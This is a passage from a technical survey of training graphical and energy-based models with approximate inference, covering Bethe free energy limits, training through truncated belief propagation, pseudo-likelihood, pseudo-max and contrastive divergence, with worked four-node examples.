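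Belief propagation can reproduce the data only if some θ puts a minimum of F at the data's marginals. A minimum needs zero slope and upward curvature. The same formula as before, with ρ = 1, always gives a θ that makes the slope zero there. But θ appears only in the linear term −θ · μ, so changing it changes the slope of F without altering its curvature. If F curves downwards in some direction at the data's marginals, no θ can create a minimum there.

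Heinemann and Globerson discovered this obstacle, as did Pitkow, Ahmadian and Miller (2011) independently in *Learning unbelievable marginal probabilities*. After fitting with the simple formula, belief propagation always has a fixed point at the data, but that point may be unstable, so that even a tiny disturbance sends the messages elsewhere. Belief propagation may then fail to reproduce the data, contrary to what earlier work had stated.

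### A limit of 3/8 on the four-node graph

The four-node graph is small enough to calculate the curvature by hand. Let c be the correlation between two nodes, so that a pair agrees with probability (1 + c)/2. Keep c fixed and move all four nodes' averages away from zero together. The Bethe entropy is six pair entropies minus eight node entropies (each node has three neighbours, so the formula subtracts its entropy twice). Differentiating twice at the point where every node is +1 half the time gives the curvature of F in this direction:

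12/(1 + c) − 8.

This is positive only if c < ½, which means that a pair agrees less than 75 per cent of the time and both nodes are +1 with probability below 3/8. The same calculation for the tree-reweighted entropy gives 6/(1 + c) − 2, which is always at least 1.

In the model that generates the data, c reaches the limit of ½ at J = 0.316, so the running example, with J = 0.4 and c = 0.646, is beyond it. Pitkow and colleagues call such targets unbelievable marginals, and used this four-node graph to prove that they exist.

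Heinemann and Globerson derived a more general limit. Suppose every node is +1 with probability μᵥ, every linked pair is jointly +1 with probability μₑ, and r is the number of nodes divided by the number of edges. Then no parameters work if

μₑ > [(1 − r)μᵥ² + (r/2)μᵥ] / (1 − r/2).

For four nodes and six edges, r = 2/3. With μᵥ = ½, the right-hand side is (1/12 + 1/6)/(2/3) = 3/8, which matches the curvature calculation. The next table gives the limit for other graphs, also with μᵥ = ½. For comparison, independent nodes would agree half the time.

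| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Limit on μₑ | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single loop of ten nodes | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Three-by-three grid, wrapped at the edges | 9 | 18 | 0.333 | 66.7% |
| Four nodes, all linked | 4 | 6 | 0.375 | 75% |
| Eight nodes, all linked | 8 | 28 | 0.292 | 58.3% |
| A hundred nodes, all linked | 100 | 4,950 | 0.253 | 50.5% |

On a large, densely linked graph, learning can match almost no positive correlations. Passing the test doesn't guarantee a match in general, but on the wrapped grid the test seems to give the exact limit. When Heinemann and Globerson ran gradient ascent on that grid with targets just inside the limit, it matched the data.

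This failure would remain even if a program could always find a global minimum of the Bethe free energy. The approximate likelihood is concave in θ, so learning can't get stuck at a worse local maximum. But at the θ that maximizes it, the free energy can have two equally low minima, with the data's marginals between them.

### Learning that cycles

The four-node example shows how these two minima arise. If J is the only parameter, belief propagation gives the following answers as J increases. To match the data, the second column must be 50 per cent and the third 82.3 per cent.

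| Coupling J | A node is +1 | A pair agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.400 (true value) | 50% | 69.0% |
| 0.549 | 50% | 75.0% |
| 0.583 | 80% or 20% | 82.3% |
| 0.768 (simple formula) | 97% or 3% | 96.3% |

At the true coupling, belief propagation underestimates how often pairs agree, so learning increases J. This helps until J passes 0.549, when the balanced answer becomes unstable. In each round of message passing, a node combines messages from two neighbours to compute the one it sends to the third, which multiplies any small imbalance by 2 tanh J. Above 0.549 this factor is greater than 1, so the imbalance grows until every node is probably +1 or every node is probably −1. The simple formula gives a J of 0.768, well above this threshold.

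The model can also have a second parameter, h, that raises the score of +1 at every node. The learning rule changes each parameter in proportion to the data's average minus belief propagation's average. With J near 0.583 and h slightly above zero, belief propagation gives each node a 0.8 probability of being +1. This is higher than in the data, so the rule lowers h. When h falls below zero, the probability jumps to 0.2 and the rule raises h again. With a step size of 0.01, h might alternate between +0.003 and −0.003. With a smaller step size, h moves less, but the computed probability still jumps between 0.8 and 0.2.

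Pitkow and colleagues observed such cycles in their experiments. The parameters cycled through a fixed sequence of values, and belief propagation's estimates jumped back and forth across the region where no stable estimate can exist. In the four-node perceptron example, by contrast, belief propagation made θ grow without limit although usable parameters existed.

### Averaging over the cycle

In the cycle just described, half the runs give 80 per cent and half give 20, so they average to the correct 50. Pairs agree 82.3 per cent of the time in both states. The average therefore matches the data exactly, although no single run does.

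Pitkow and colleagues proved that whenever learning settles into a steady pattern, belief propagation's answers, averaged over that pattern, equal the data's averages. The parameters have no overall drift, so the average update is zero. The average update is the step size times the difference between the data's averages and the average of belief propagation's answers, so that difference must be zero. Ensemble belief propagation uses this result by running belief propagation at several parameter settings from the pattern and averaging the answers.

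If no possible average of stable answers equals the target, a steady pattern cannot exist and the parameters grow without limit. Pitkow and colleagues never saw this in their experiments.

They measured how common unreachable targets are by generating random models with eight nodes, each linked to all the others. When the standard deviation of the couplings exceeded about ¼, most models had marginals that belief propagation could not reproduce with any parameters. At ⅓, 370 of 500 targets were unreachable.

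On those 370 targets, they ran belief propagation once with the parameters that had generated the target, once with parameters from the simple formula, and once with the best parameters found during learning. All three runs gave poor marginals. Averaging over the last 100 steps of learning reduced the error by orders of magnitude. Drawing parameters at random from a normal distribution fitted to those steps was less accurate, but still much better than any single run.

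These experiments measured only how well the average reproduced the marginals used for training. Pitkow and colleagues expect ensembles to help models that make predictions from new inputs, but they did not test this. The four-node example gives a reason to doubt it. Suppose again that new evidence shows that node 1 is +1, so the correct probability for node 2 is 82.3 per cent.

| Belief propagation with | A pair agrees | Node 2 is +1, given that node 1 is |
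|---|---|---|
| True coupling (0.4) | 69.0% | 83.7% |
| Average over the learning cycle | 82.3% | 94.6% |

The evidence about node 1 pushes both halves of the cycle towards +1, so they no longer balance. Learning has made this prediction much worse than it would have been with the true coupling, even though the averaged marginals match the data perfectly. The tree-reweighted method gave 77.7 per cent, which is also wrong but much closer. Moment matching is therefore useful mainly when the solver is also stable.

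### Restoring the curvature

Training can avoid these failures by using a convex approximation. In *Bethe Learning of Conditional Random Fields via MAP Decoding*, Tang, Ruozzi and colleagues (2015) reduced the weights ρ until the free energy was convex, then found the parameters with an algorithm that needs only a MAP solver. They also proved that the ordinary Bethe free energy is already convex when each output is a matching, which is a set of pairs where no item belongs to two pairs, such as a university's roommate assignments. Belief propagation's entropy is therefore safe for learning matchings, even on graphs with many cycles.

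For other models, the convexity of the Bethe free energy helps indicate when the Bethe approximation can be trusted. Leisenberger, Knoll and Pernkopf (2024), in *On the Convexity and Reliability of the Bethe Free Energy Approximation*, distinguished three stages as interactions grow stronger. The free energy is convex at first, then loses its convexity but keeps a single minimum, and finally has several minima. In their experiments on grids and random graphs, the approximation was mostly accurate in the convex stage but could be inaccurate even when there was a single minimum, and the loss of convexity was often a good predictor of where accuracy would collapse.

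Marginals can still be poor on the safe side of this boundary. One of their convexity tests is exact for symmetric graphs in which every pair of nodes is linked, where it finds the point at which the balanced answer becomes unstable. On the four-node graph, that point is J = 0.549. At J = 0.4, belief propagation has a single stable answer, but it underestimates pair agreement by 13 percentage points.

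Another approach keeps belief propagation but limits the interactions that training may learn. *DeepFlow* (Baxter, 2026) derives limits under which belief propagation converges to a unique answer from any starting point, for use in neural networks that label images. If each pixel has two possible labels and four neighbours, and all interactions are equally strong, a disagreement between neighbours may at most halve a labelling's weight. On the four-node graph, Baxter's condition is 2 tanh J < 1, or J < 0.549. This prevents the jumps between fixed points, but unreachable targets remain unreachable. Within the limit, if each node is +1 half the time, pairs still agree less than 75 per cent of the time.

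Heinemann and Globerson note that the Bethe approximation often gives more accurate marginals than convex alternatives, as Wainwright also found for weak interactions. They do not conclude that people should stop using it for training. *Amortized Bethe Free Energy Minimization for Learning MRFs* (2019) trained neural networks to output approximate minimisers of the Bethe free energy. This took less time than other approximate methods and gave competitive models.

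A more recent comparison was less favourable to approximate marginals. *SceneProp* (2025) presents a system that searches an image for the objects named in a description, using the relationships between them. Training with generalised belief propagation, an extension that works with larger groups of variables, gave lower accuracy than training with ordinary belief propagation on tree-structured descriptions, where the ordinary method is exact. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to the approximate objective, whose best parameters differ from those of the exact one.

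## Training through the solver that will be used, or without a solver

Moment matching makes a solver reproduce the frequencies in the training data, but people usually want correct labels for new inputs. Training can aim at this directly by running the approximate solver on each training input, measuring the loss of its answer, and changing the parameters to reduce that loss. Another option is to train without a solver, using an objective that needs no inference over the whole output.

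### One round of messages on the four-node graph

In *Empirical Risk Minimization of Graphical Model Parameters Given Approximate Inference*, Stoyanov, Ropson and Eisner (2011) proposed the direct approach, called minimum-risk training. They treat the model, the solver and the rule that turns marginals into an output as a single function of θ, and minimise that function's average loss on the training data.

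The four-node graph from the previous section, with its true coupling of J = 0.4, is small enough to work through by hand. The task is again to predict node 2 after observing that node 1 is +1, and the correct probability that node 2 is also +1 is 82.3 per cent. Suppose there is time for only one round of messages among the three unobserved nodes. Each message is half the log-odds it contributes in favour of +1.

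Starting from J = 0.4, the forward calculation is:

1. Node 1 sends each of the other nodes a message of J = 0.4.
2. Each unobserved node passes this evidence on to the other two, weakened to atanh(tanh J · tanh J) = 0.145.
3. Node 2 adds up its messages, 0.4 + 2 × 0.145 = 0.691, which gives a probability of σ(2 × 0.691) = 79.9 per cent.

The loss is minus the log of the probability given to node 2's true label, averaged over the data. Its derivative with respect to node 2's total is 2(0.799 − 0.823) = −0.047. The backward calculation then finds the derivative of the total with respect to J, which is 2.328: 1 from the direct message and 0.664 from each of the two relayed messages. The derivative of the loss with respect to J is therefore −0.047 × 2.328 = −0.110, so gradient descent increases J, although J already has its true value. J stops increasing at 0.433, where one round of messages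 gives 82.3 per cent.

| Rounds used in training | Fitted J | Prediction with the same number of rounds | Prediction after convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.768 | 82.3% | 98.5% |
| 1 | 0.433 | 82.3% | 86.4% |
| 2 | 0.395 | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| until convergence | 0.383 | 82.3% | 82.3% |

Training through the solver finds a coupling that makes the prediction right for whatever number of rounds the solver runs during training. Moment matching with belief propagation led to a prediction of 94.6 per cent in the same situation. But a coupling fitted for one round is wrong for a solver that runs longer.

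### The backward pass in general

*Approximation-Aware Dependency Parsing by Belief Propagation* (Gormley, Dredze and Eisner, 2015) describes the full algorithm for a parser. The forward pass computes the local scores from θ, sets all messages to a uniform starting value, updates them for a fixed number of rounds, combines the last messages into marginals, and computes the loss. The backward pass applies the chain rule to the same steps in reverse, finding the derivative of the loss with respect to the marginals, then the last messages, then the messages one round earlier, and so on back to the local scores and θ. The whole calculation takes about twice as long as the forward pass alone.

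If the program's final step always picks the most probable label, a tiny change in θ usually leaves the output unchanged, so the derivative is zero. In *Minimum-Risk Training of Approximate CRF-Based NLP Systems*, Stoyanov and Eisner (2012) therefore replaced this step during training with a random choice that strongly favours probable labels, and trained on the expected loss.

Approximate likelihood training puts the solver's marginals into a gradient formula that is correct only for exact marginals, which causes the bias b. Backpropagating through the solver instead gives the exact gradient of the loss on the solver's output, even if the messages are far from converging. But the solver's limitations remain, so this method can't solve Kulesza and Pereira's triangle either.

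### Votes, seminars and parse trees

Stoyanov and colleagues found that minimum-risk training gave significantly lower test loss on artificial data than approximate likelihood training, sometimes by an order of magnitude. Stoyanov and Eisner then tried it on three language tasks. The first was to predict the votes of members of the US Congress from their speeches in a debate, including their references to one another. The second was to extract speakers, places and times from seminar announcements, where repeated names should usually get the same label. The third was to assign several topics to a document, with a link between every pair of topics.

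The table gives accuracy for votes and F-scores for the other tasks. All the approximate models make predictions with ordinary belief propagation. The other solver, max-product belief propagation, looks for the best output instead of computing marginals.

| Training | Votes | Seminars | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline with exact inference | 71.2 | 87.1 | 81.6 |
| Approximate likelihood | 78.2 | 89.5 | 84.0 |
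| Minimum risk, through the other solver | 80.1 | 90.7 | 84.4 |
| Minimum risk, through the same solver | 84.5 | 90.9 | 84.6 |

Training through the same solver used for prediction helped a lot on votes and hardly at all on the other two tasks. When max-product made the vote predictions, training through max-product gave 85.1 per cent and training through ordinary belief propagation gave 83.6. On topics, the improvement over approximate likelihood was small and not significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

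Part of these gains may come from training on the task's own loss, which would help even with exact inference. Gormley and colleagues better separated this effect from the benefit of training through the solver. Their parser scores individual links between words and pairs of links, which create cycles. They trained it to reduce the squared difference between the solver's marginals and the correct answers (1 for a link in the correct tree and 0 for any other). In English, a parser trained this way was at least as accurate after two rounds of messages as a likelihood-trained parser was after any number of rounds from one to eight.

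They also compared exact and approximate inference on a model where both were feasible. After likelihood training, exact inference got 91.62 per cent of test words right, and four rounds of belief propagation got 91.25. When they trained through the solver, the results were 91.66 and 91.63. Training through the solver therefore removed almost all of the loss from approximate inference and barely changed the result with exact inference.

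The average gains across 19 languages were modest and depended on how much the solver had to approximate. The last column excludes Czech because its gains were unusually large.

| Inference | Average gain over likelihood training (points) | Without Czech |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, on the model without pairs of links | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| 1 round | +0.68 | +0.51 |
| 2 rounds | +0.41 | +0.30 |
| 4 rounds | +0.19 | +0.03 |
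| 8 rounds | +0.31 | +0.08 |

With four or more rounds, the advantage of training through the solver was close to zero outside Czech, and likelihood training did better in several languages. Training through the solver helped mainly when the solver had to stop early.

### Labelling images with a truncated solver

*Learning Graphical Model Parameters with Approximate Marginal Inference* (Domke, 2013) studies images, whose pixel grids have many more cycles than a sentence. Domke noticed that training often fails if inference stops too soon. An error of 0.001 in the marginals barely affects a prediction, but it can distort the gradient enough to stop learning. A program can therefore spend most of its training time computing marginals more precisely than test-time predictions require. Domke's solution, truncated fitting, fixes the number of inference iterations and differentiates exactly what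 those iterations compute.

The experiments covered removing noise from black-and-white images, separating horses from their backgrounds, and labelling outdoor scenes with eight classes. The table shows the percentage of test pixels labelled wrongly. The solver is tree-reweighted message passing. Training through it minimises the negative log of the marginals it gives to the correct labels of neighbouring pairs.

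| Task | Approximate likelihood | Through the solver | Pseudo-likelihood | No interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising, low noise | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 12.9 |
| Denoising, medium noise | 9.7 | 9.6 | 11.2 | 36.8 |
| Denoising, high noise | 14.3 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 42.4 |
| Horses, 10 iterations | 41.6 | 9.4 | | 12.5 |
| Horses, 40 iterations | 10.9 | 9.2 | 24.9 | 12.5 |
| Scenes, 5 iterations | 87.7 | 22.6 | | 29.9 |
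| Scenes, 20 iterations | 24.8 | 22.1 | 51.9 | 29.9 |

Approximate likelihood training diverges when the solver runs for only a few iterations. With zero iterations, the solver returns its starting marginals whatever θ is, so the approximate log-likelihood is linear in θ and generally has no maximum. Training through the solver loses less than one percentage point when the solver is stopped early.

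Training through the solver also helps more when the solver is weaker. Mean field inference ignores the dependence between variables and repeatedly updates each one's probabilities from its neighbours' current averages. On the horses data with 40 iterations of mean field, the error was 20.0 per cent after approximate likelihood training and 10.7 per cent after training through the solver. With tree-reweighted message passing, the difference was 1.7 percentage points.

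Domke attributes the results on noisy images to misspecification, meaning that no parameters make the model match the data's true distribution. A separate experiment on a chain, where inference is exact, supports this. Domke shifted the labels along the chain by various distances so that the model's links no longer fitted the data. All the methods got worse, but those trained with losses based on marginals got worse more slowly than those trained with the likelihood. In the denoising experiment, however, noisier pixels also make predictions depend more on interactions, which is where the solver's errors arise, so misspecification and solver error may both contribute.

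### The price of fitting to one solver

Minimum-risk objectives are usually not convex, even when the inference problem is, so training can stop at a poor local minimum. Stoyanov and Eisner started with approximate likelihood, switched to squared error, and gradually changed that into the loss they wanted. Gormley and colleagues also tried a smoothed version of their parser's error count, but when they used it from the start, it did worse than both likelihood and squared error.

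Memory is a second cost, because the backward pass needs the messages from every iteration. For a 200-by-300 image with two labels per pixel, one iteration produces about 478,000 numbers, and forty iterations produce 19 million. *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems*, a comparison of methods for reconstructing images, points out that this linear growth limits how many steps training can use. (Truncated backpropagation saves memory by differentiating only the last few steps, but this brings back a biased gradient.)

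The fitted parameters also no longer describe the data. In the four-node example, the coupling of 0.383 makes belief propagation predict node 2 correctly when node 1 is known. With no evidence, the same coupling makes it estimate that a pair agrees 68.3 per cent of the time, when the right figure is 82.3. In *Query Training*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Lehrach and colleagues (2020) accept a lower likelihood in exchange for better marginals with the solver the model was trained for. *Recursive Inference Machines for Neural Reasoning* (2026) continues a line of work that drops the separate model and learns the inference steps directly, for example by training regression functions to predict the messages.

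Such parameters can still be useful for questions that did not occur in training. In *Cross-Block Conditioning in Deep Boltzmann Machines for Statistical Data Fusion*, Niimi (2026) combined datasets that share background variables but record different outcomes, so no training row contained both sets of outcomes. Niimi trained a network with hidden variables through a fixed number of mean field steps. At test time, adding one set of outcomes as evidence when predicting the other improved accuracy in all 40 settings, but the average gains were only 0.19 and 0.36 percentage points on the two datasets.

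In recent work on solvers for physical equations, the number of steps covered in training has mattered in practice. *diffSPH* (2025) trained a network to correct a simple solver for the wave equation. Training on only one step at a time led to high-frequency errors when the network and solver ran repeatedly. Training over several consecutive steps made the simulation much more stable.

However, *Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers* (2026) trained its network with five steps and then ran it for 15 to 120. At each step, the network receives a new measurement of how far the current solution is from satisfying the equation, and training penalises the error after each of the five steps, not just the last. The four-node solver has neither feature, and its fitted coupling is right for only one number of rounds. *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems* (2025) suggests randomly varying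 the number of steps and the starting point to stabilise training.

Extra parameters can make it easier to compensate for a rough solver. *Deep Unfolding with Approximated Computations for Rapid Optimization* (2025) turns each step of an optimiser into a layer with its own parameters. Training can then adjust each step separately to offset both the missing iterations and the approximations that reduce the computation in each step.

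### Pseudo-likelihood

Pseudo-likelihood avoids the solver by replacing log p(y) with

Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | all the other variables).

Each term in the pseudolikelihood compares only the possible values of one variable, with the others fixed at their values in the data, so the partition function cancels. For continuous variables, score matching avoids the partition function in a different way.

On the four-node graph, the calculation needs only two frequencies. When nodes 2, 3 and 4 agree, node 1 agrees with them 91.7 per cent of the time, and when they split two to one, it joins the majority 69.0 per cent of the time. The model's probabilities for these events are σ(6J) and σ(2J), and both match the observed frequencies at J = 0.4, the true value. More generally, if the data come from a model with the same structure as the one being fitted, then under mild conditions the pseudo-likelihood estimate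 converges to the true parameters as the data grow. Domke credits this result to the statistician Julian Besag.

Correct parameters do not correct the solver, though. At J = 0.4, belief propagation's prediction for node 2 is still slightly too high.

If the model's structure is wrong, its parameters can be wrong too. Take three nodes in a row, with a model that links only neighbours and uses the same J for both links. Suppose that in the data the two end nodes are always equal and the middle one agrees with them 75 per cent of the time. Exact likelihood training gives J = 0.549, and neighbours in the model then agree 75 per cent of the time, as in the data. Pseudo-likelihood gives J = 0.378, and neighbours agree only 68 per cent of the time. Pseudo-likelihood lowers J because the model counts the end nodes as two separate pieces of evidence about the middle one, although the second repeats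 the first.

In Domke's experiments, pseudo-likelihood matched the other methods on slightly noisy images but did badly on real images, which violate the model's assumptions in many ways at once. On horses and scenes, it had the largest error of the four methods in the table, and a model with no interactions did much better. Pseudo-likelihood also learns to predict each label from the correct labels of its neighbours, which are unknown at test time, just as a tagger trained only on correct histories learns to rely on them.

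### Pseudo-max

*More data means less inference* (Sontag, Meshi and colleagues, 2010) applied the same idea to MAP inference. Its pseudo-max method requires the correct output to outscore only the outputs that differ from it in one variable. With 14 yes-or-no labels, this gives 14 constraints per example instead of 16,383. Pseudo-max drops constraints, whereas an LP relaxation adds them, so pseudo-max keeps every good θ but may also accept bad ones.

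Whether it does depends on the inputs. Suppose two labels y₁ and y₂ are each 0 or 1, the score is Jy₁y₂ + x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, and the true J is 1. If the two inputs always have the same value x, the correct output is (1, 1) when x is above −½ and (0, 0) when it is below. Pseudo-max never compares these two outputs, because they differ in both labels. The examples labelled (1, 1) only require that J + x not be negative, and those labelled (0, 0) don't constrain J at all. Pseudo-max therefore accepts any J of at least ½. If it chose J = 5, the model would predict (1, 1) for every x above −2.5.

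Now suppose x₂ is large and positive, so y₂ is always 1, while x₁ varies. The correct y₁ changes from 0 to 1 at x₁ = −1. The two outputs on either side of that point differ in one label, so examples close to it determine J accurately.

Sontag and colleagues proved that for binary variables with pairwise interactions, pseudo-max finds the true parameters in the limit of infinite data. The proof assumes that every input has a nonzero probability density and that each label is always the true model's highest-scoring output. They also proved that deciding whether any parameters fit a given training set perfectly is NP-hard, so even when pseudo-max satisfies all its own constraints, there is no efficient general way to check that the result is correct.

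In a test with ten artificial labels, pseudo-max had a higher error than exact training on small training sets, but the gap closed as the sets grew. On Reuters news articles with five labels, a small gap remained even with all 23,149 training examples. Sontag and colleagues suggest that there may have been too little data or that the conditions for consistency may not have held.

Their best practical result came from data that clearly violated those conditions. They predicted the positions of side chains in proteins using a model with only eight parameters, and no setting of these came close to a perfect fit to the training data. With ten training proteins, pseudo-max took three seconds, about a thousandth of the time needed by cutting planes with an LP relaxation. With 50 proteins it took less than a minute, and its test error was below the 25.6 per cent of the best earlier parameters, which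 came from approximate likelihood training with tree-reweighted belief propagation. The proof does not explain this success, and they left open how much label noise the method can tolerate.

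## Markov chains stopped early in energy-based models

Like pseudo-likelihood and pseudo-max, contrastive divergence avoids full inference by staying close to the training data, but it uses a sampler. It starts a Markov chain at a training example, runs it for a few steps, and treats the result as a sample from the model.

### Start at the data, take k steps, update

The likelihood gradient of an energy-based model has two parts. One lowers the energy of the training data, and the other raises the energy of samples from the current model. Without the second part, training could lower the energy everywhere by the same amount, which would leave the probabilities unchanged because they depend only on differences in energy.

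For images, the usual sampler is Langevin dynamics. Each step moves the image x a little way downhill in energy and adds noise:

x ← x − (ε²/2) ∇E(x) + εz,

where z is fresh standard normal noise. In the limit of tiny steps and infinitely many of them, x is an exact sample. In 2002 Geoffrey Hinton proposed a much shorter procedure, in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*:

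1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. Run a chain from each example for k steps, using the current energy.
3. Lower the energy at the examples and raise it at the points where the chains ended.
4. Discard the chains and go on to the next batch.

Often k is 1. If the model can match its data exactly, as in the coin example, starting the chain at the data makes the right answer a stopping point for training, whatever k is. If it can't, the update is biased. Hinton knew this but reported that simulations showed the bias "can safely be ignored because it is small" (quoted in Valsecchi Oliva, Akyildiz and Duncan, 2026, *Uniform-in-time convergence bounds for Persistent Contrastive Divergence algorithms*).

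### The objective and its missing term

Hinton derived the method from an objective. Let p₀ be the data distribution, pₖ the distribution of the chains after k steps, and p the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) is the average of log q − log p under q, and it is zero only if q and p are the same. Contrastive divergence is the difference

CDₖ = KL(p₀‖p) − KL(pₖ‖p).

A step of the chain never moves its distribution further from the model distribution p, so CDₖ is never negative. With the usual samplers, CDₖ is zero only if the data distribution equals p.

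The subtraction removes the partition function. Each divergence contains log Z, and the two copies cancel, which leaves

CDₖ = (average of E under p₀) − (average of E under pₖ) + H(pₖ) − H(p₀),

where H is the entropy. To minimise this, training needs its derivative with respect to θ. The parameters enter through E, but also through pₖ, because the chain uses the current energy to decide where to move. The derivative therefore has three terms:

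∇CDₖ = (average of ∇E under p₀) − (average of ∇E under pₖ) − R.

R is the rate at which KL(pₖ‖p) changes as θ moves the chains' end points, with p held fixed. It is hard to compute, so the algorithm drops it and uses only the first two terms. Carbone, Hua and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Training of Energy-Based Models Using Jarzynski Equality*, note that this omission started a debate about which objective, if any, the algorithm minimises.

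### An update that is not a gradient

A test can show that no such objective exists. Suppose an algorithm updates two parameters a and b in proportion to gₐ and g_b. If these are the derivatives of one function with respect to a and b, then the derivative of gₐ with respect to b must equal the derivative of g_b with respect to a, because both are the same second derivative of that function.

In a small example, two variables x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, with score ax₁ + bx₂ + 2x₁x₂. One step of the sampler redraws x₁ given x₂, then x₂ given the new x₁. The new x₁ does not depend on b, so changing b does not affect the update for a. But the new x₂ depends on a through the new x₁, and at a = b = −1, raising a by 0.1 lowers the update for b by 0.009. With exact samples, raising either parameter by 0.1 would lower the other's update by 0.012.

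Sutskever and Tieleman (2010), in *On the Convergence Properties of Contrastive Divergence*, proved that the one-step contrastive divergence update is not the gradient of any function for restricted Boltzmann machines, which are networks with a visible and a hidden layer and links only between the layers. Training therefore has no quantity that it must improve, and the usual convergence proofs do not apply. Sutskever and Tieleman constructed an artificial penalty on the parameters that makes training cycle forever, but they also proved that a stopping point exists for a large class of penalties.

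### Low energies that the chain never reaches

A chain that starts at the data and takes a few steps stays near the data, so the update can't correct an energy that is too low far from the data. Suppose x can take five positions along a line, and each position's energy is a separate parameter. The sampler proposes a move to the left or right with equal probability. It always accepts a move to lower or equal energy, and accepts a move that raises the energy by d with probability exp(−d). All the training data are at position 1.

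| Position | Energy | Data | Model | Chain after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 4.7% | 99.1% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 8 | 0% | 0.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 4 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 5 | −3 | 0% | 95.1% | 0% |

This model is very bad, because it puts 95 per cent of its probability on position 5, where there are no data. The exact gradient would raise the energy of position 5 by 0.951 times the step size. Contrastive divergence with one, two or three steps does not change that energy, because the chain needs at least four moves to reach position 5. With four steps, the average update is 0.00002 times the step size. A chain takes about 12,400 steps on average to reach position 5.

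The measured gradient is also misleading. When the chain runs for one step, its frequencies differ from the data's by less than one percentage point at every position, so training appears almost finished.

### Small cases and falling likelihoods

When a chain mixes quickly, the bias can be small. In the three-node example from the previous section, the model links only neighbours, although the two end nodes always agree. If each step of the chain redraws one randomly chosen node given the others, the average update after one step (k = 1) is proportional to the gradient of the pseudo-likelihood, so training stops at the same wrong answer as before. More steps move the result towards the maximum-likelihood answer.

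| Steps k | Fitted J | Neighbours agree in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.378 | 68.0% |
| 2 | 0.452 | 71.2% |
| 3 | 0.497 | 73.0% |
| 6 | 0.541 | 74.7% |
| 10 | 0.549 | 75.0% |
| exact | 0.549 | 75.0% |

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton (2005), in *On Contrastive Divergence Learning*, studied Boltzmann machines small enough for exact calculation. They concluded that contrastive divergence is biased in general but that the bias is typically very small. They suggested training first with contrastive divergence, which is fast, and then fine-tuning with slower maximum-likelihood learning.

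In *Empirical Analysis of the Divergence of Gibbs Sampling Based Learning Algorithms for Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Fischer and Igel (2010) reported that the log-likelihood on small artificial datasets could rise at first and then fall steadily as training continued, especially when the data were hard for the model to fit. Practitioners often monitored the reconstruction error, which measures how much a short run of the chain changes the training examples, but it did not reveal the fall. A carefully chosen penalty on large weights could prevent the fall.

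These two results are compatible. Training usually starts with small weights, which let the chain mix quickly, and mixing slows as the weights grow. A value of k that causes almost no bias at the start can therefore be far too small later.

### Energies that fit the length of the chain

*On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* explains why deep networks trained with short chains produce unrealistic images when the chains are run for longer. In its short-run experiments, each chain started from random noise and took 100 Langevin steps. Training adjusted the slope of the energy so that the chains went from noise to realistic images in just those 100 steps.

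Suppose that distance is 20. With 100 steps, training makes each move about 0.2 long, and with 200 steps, about 0.1. Doubling the number of steps therefore doesn't bring the chain any closer to its long-run distribution. The energy also keeps falling beyond the realistic images, so a chain that runs longer continues to oversaturated pictures with much lower energy than any real photograph.

In successful training, the energy difference between data and samples oscillates around zero whether or not the chains have converged, so we can't detect unconverged chains from the training curve either.

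When chains start at the data and the sampler adds too little noise, each chain does little more than descend the energy, so it easily ends at a lower energy than the example it started from. The training updates then flatten the energy until it is nearly the same everywhere and the model has learned nothing.

The same paper describes networks whose samples stayed realistic over long runs. Training them required careful tuning and much more sampling. The noise had to match the spread of the data in its narrowest direction, and plain gradient descent with a low learning rate worked better than the popular optimiser Adam. Chains carried over from one update to the next needed 500 steps per update, while chains restarted from noise needed about 20,000.

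Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane (2021) described two regimes of training in *Equilibrium and Non-Equilibrium Regimes in the Learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*. In the equilibrium regime, k exceeds the model's mixing time, and the update is close to the exact gradient. But the mixing time grows as the model learns, and once it exceeds k, training enters the out-of-equilibrium regime. A model trained there generates its best samples after about k steps from the starting distribution used in training, and worse ones after many more. The two-step coin does the same, giving the correct 70 per cent heads after two steps but 82 per cent after three.

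The theorem by Agoritsas and colleagues, described in the first section, explains this pattern. Decelle and colleagues therefore recommend a small k to get convincing samples quickly, and a large or growing k to learn the correct long-run distribution.

### Keeping the sampler and discarding the energy

*Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* keeps the short chain as its generator. The paper concedes that this is "a wrong sampler of a wrong model", but argues that the chain is still valid because its averages match the data's.

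The argument is clearest for an energy that is a weighted sum of fixed features. Many distributions share the data's average features, and the maximum-likelihood model is the one with the highest entropy. If training converges, the short chain's output q also has those average features. The paper shows that

KL(q‖p*) = H(p*) − H(q),

where p* is the maximum-likelihood model. The chain's distance from p* is therefore exactly the entropy it lacks. This is a reason to start chains from uniform noise, which has the highest possible entropy, and to run them for as many steps as the computing budget allows.

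The starting noise of a short chain can also serve as a code for the image it produces, because the chain hasn't run long enough to converge and make its output independent of that noise. The paper interpolates between two generated faces by mixing their starting noise, and reconstructs a given photograph by searching for noise that leads to it.

Training with chains stopped early can leave the model without a usable density. A correct energy lets people compare the probability of two inputs, flag unusual ones, or fill in part of an image with samples from the right conditional distribution. Dai and Du also describe adding the energies of separately trained models to combine their requirements, for example to find a plausible robot movement that also avoids an obstacle. They note that this depends on how accurate each energy is. An energy that gives the right samples only when a chain runs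 for 100 steps from noise is not guaranteed to support any of these uses.

Good samples are therefore weak evidence that the density is accurate. *Learning the Stein Discrepancy for Training and Evaluating Energy-Based Models without Sampling* (Grathwohl, Wang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the error is hard to quantify because it depends on the model and on the sampler's step size, number of steps and starting distribution.

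### Persistent chains

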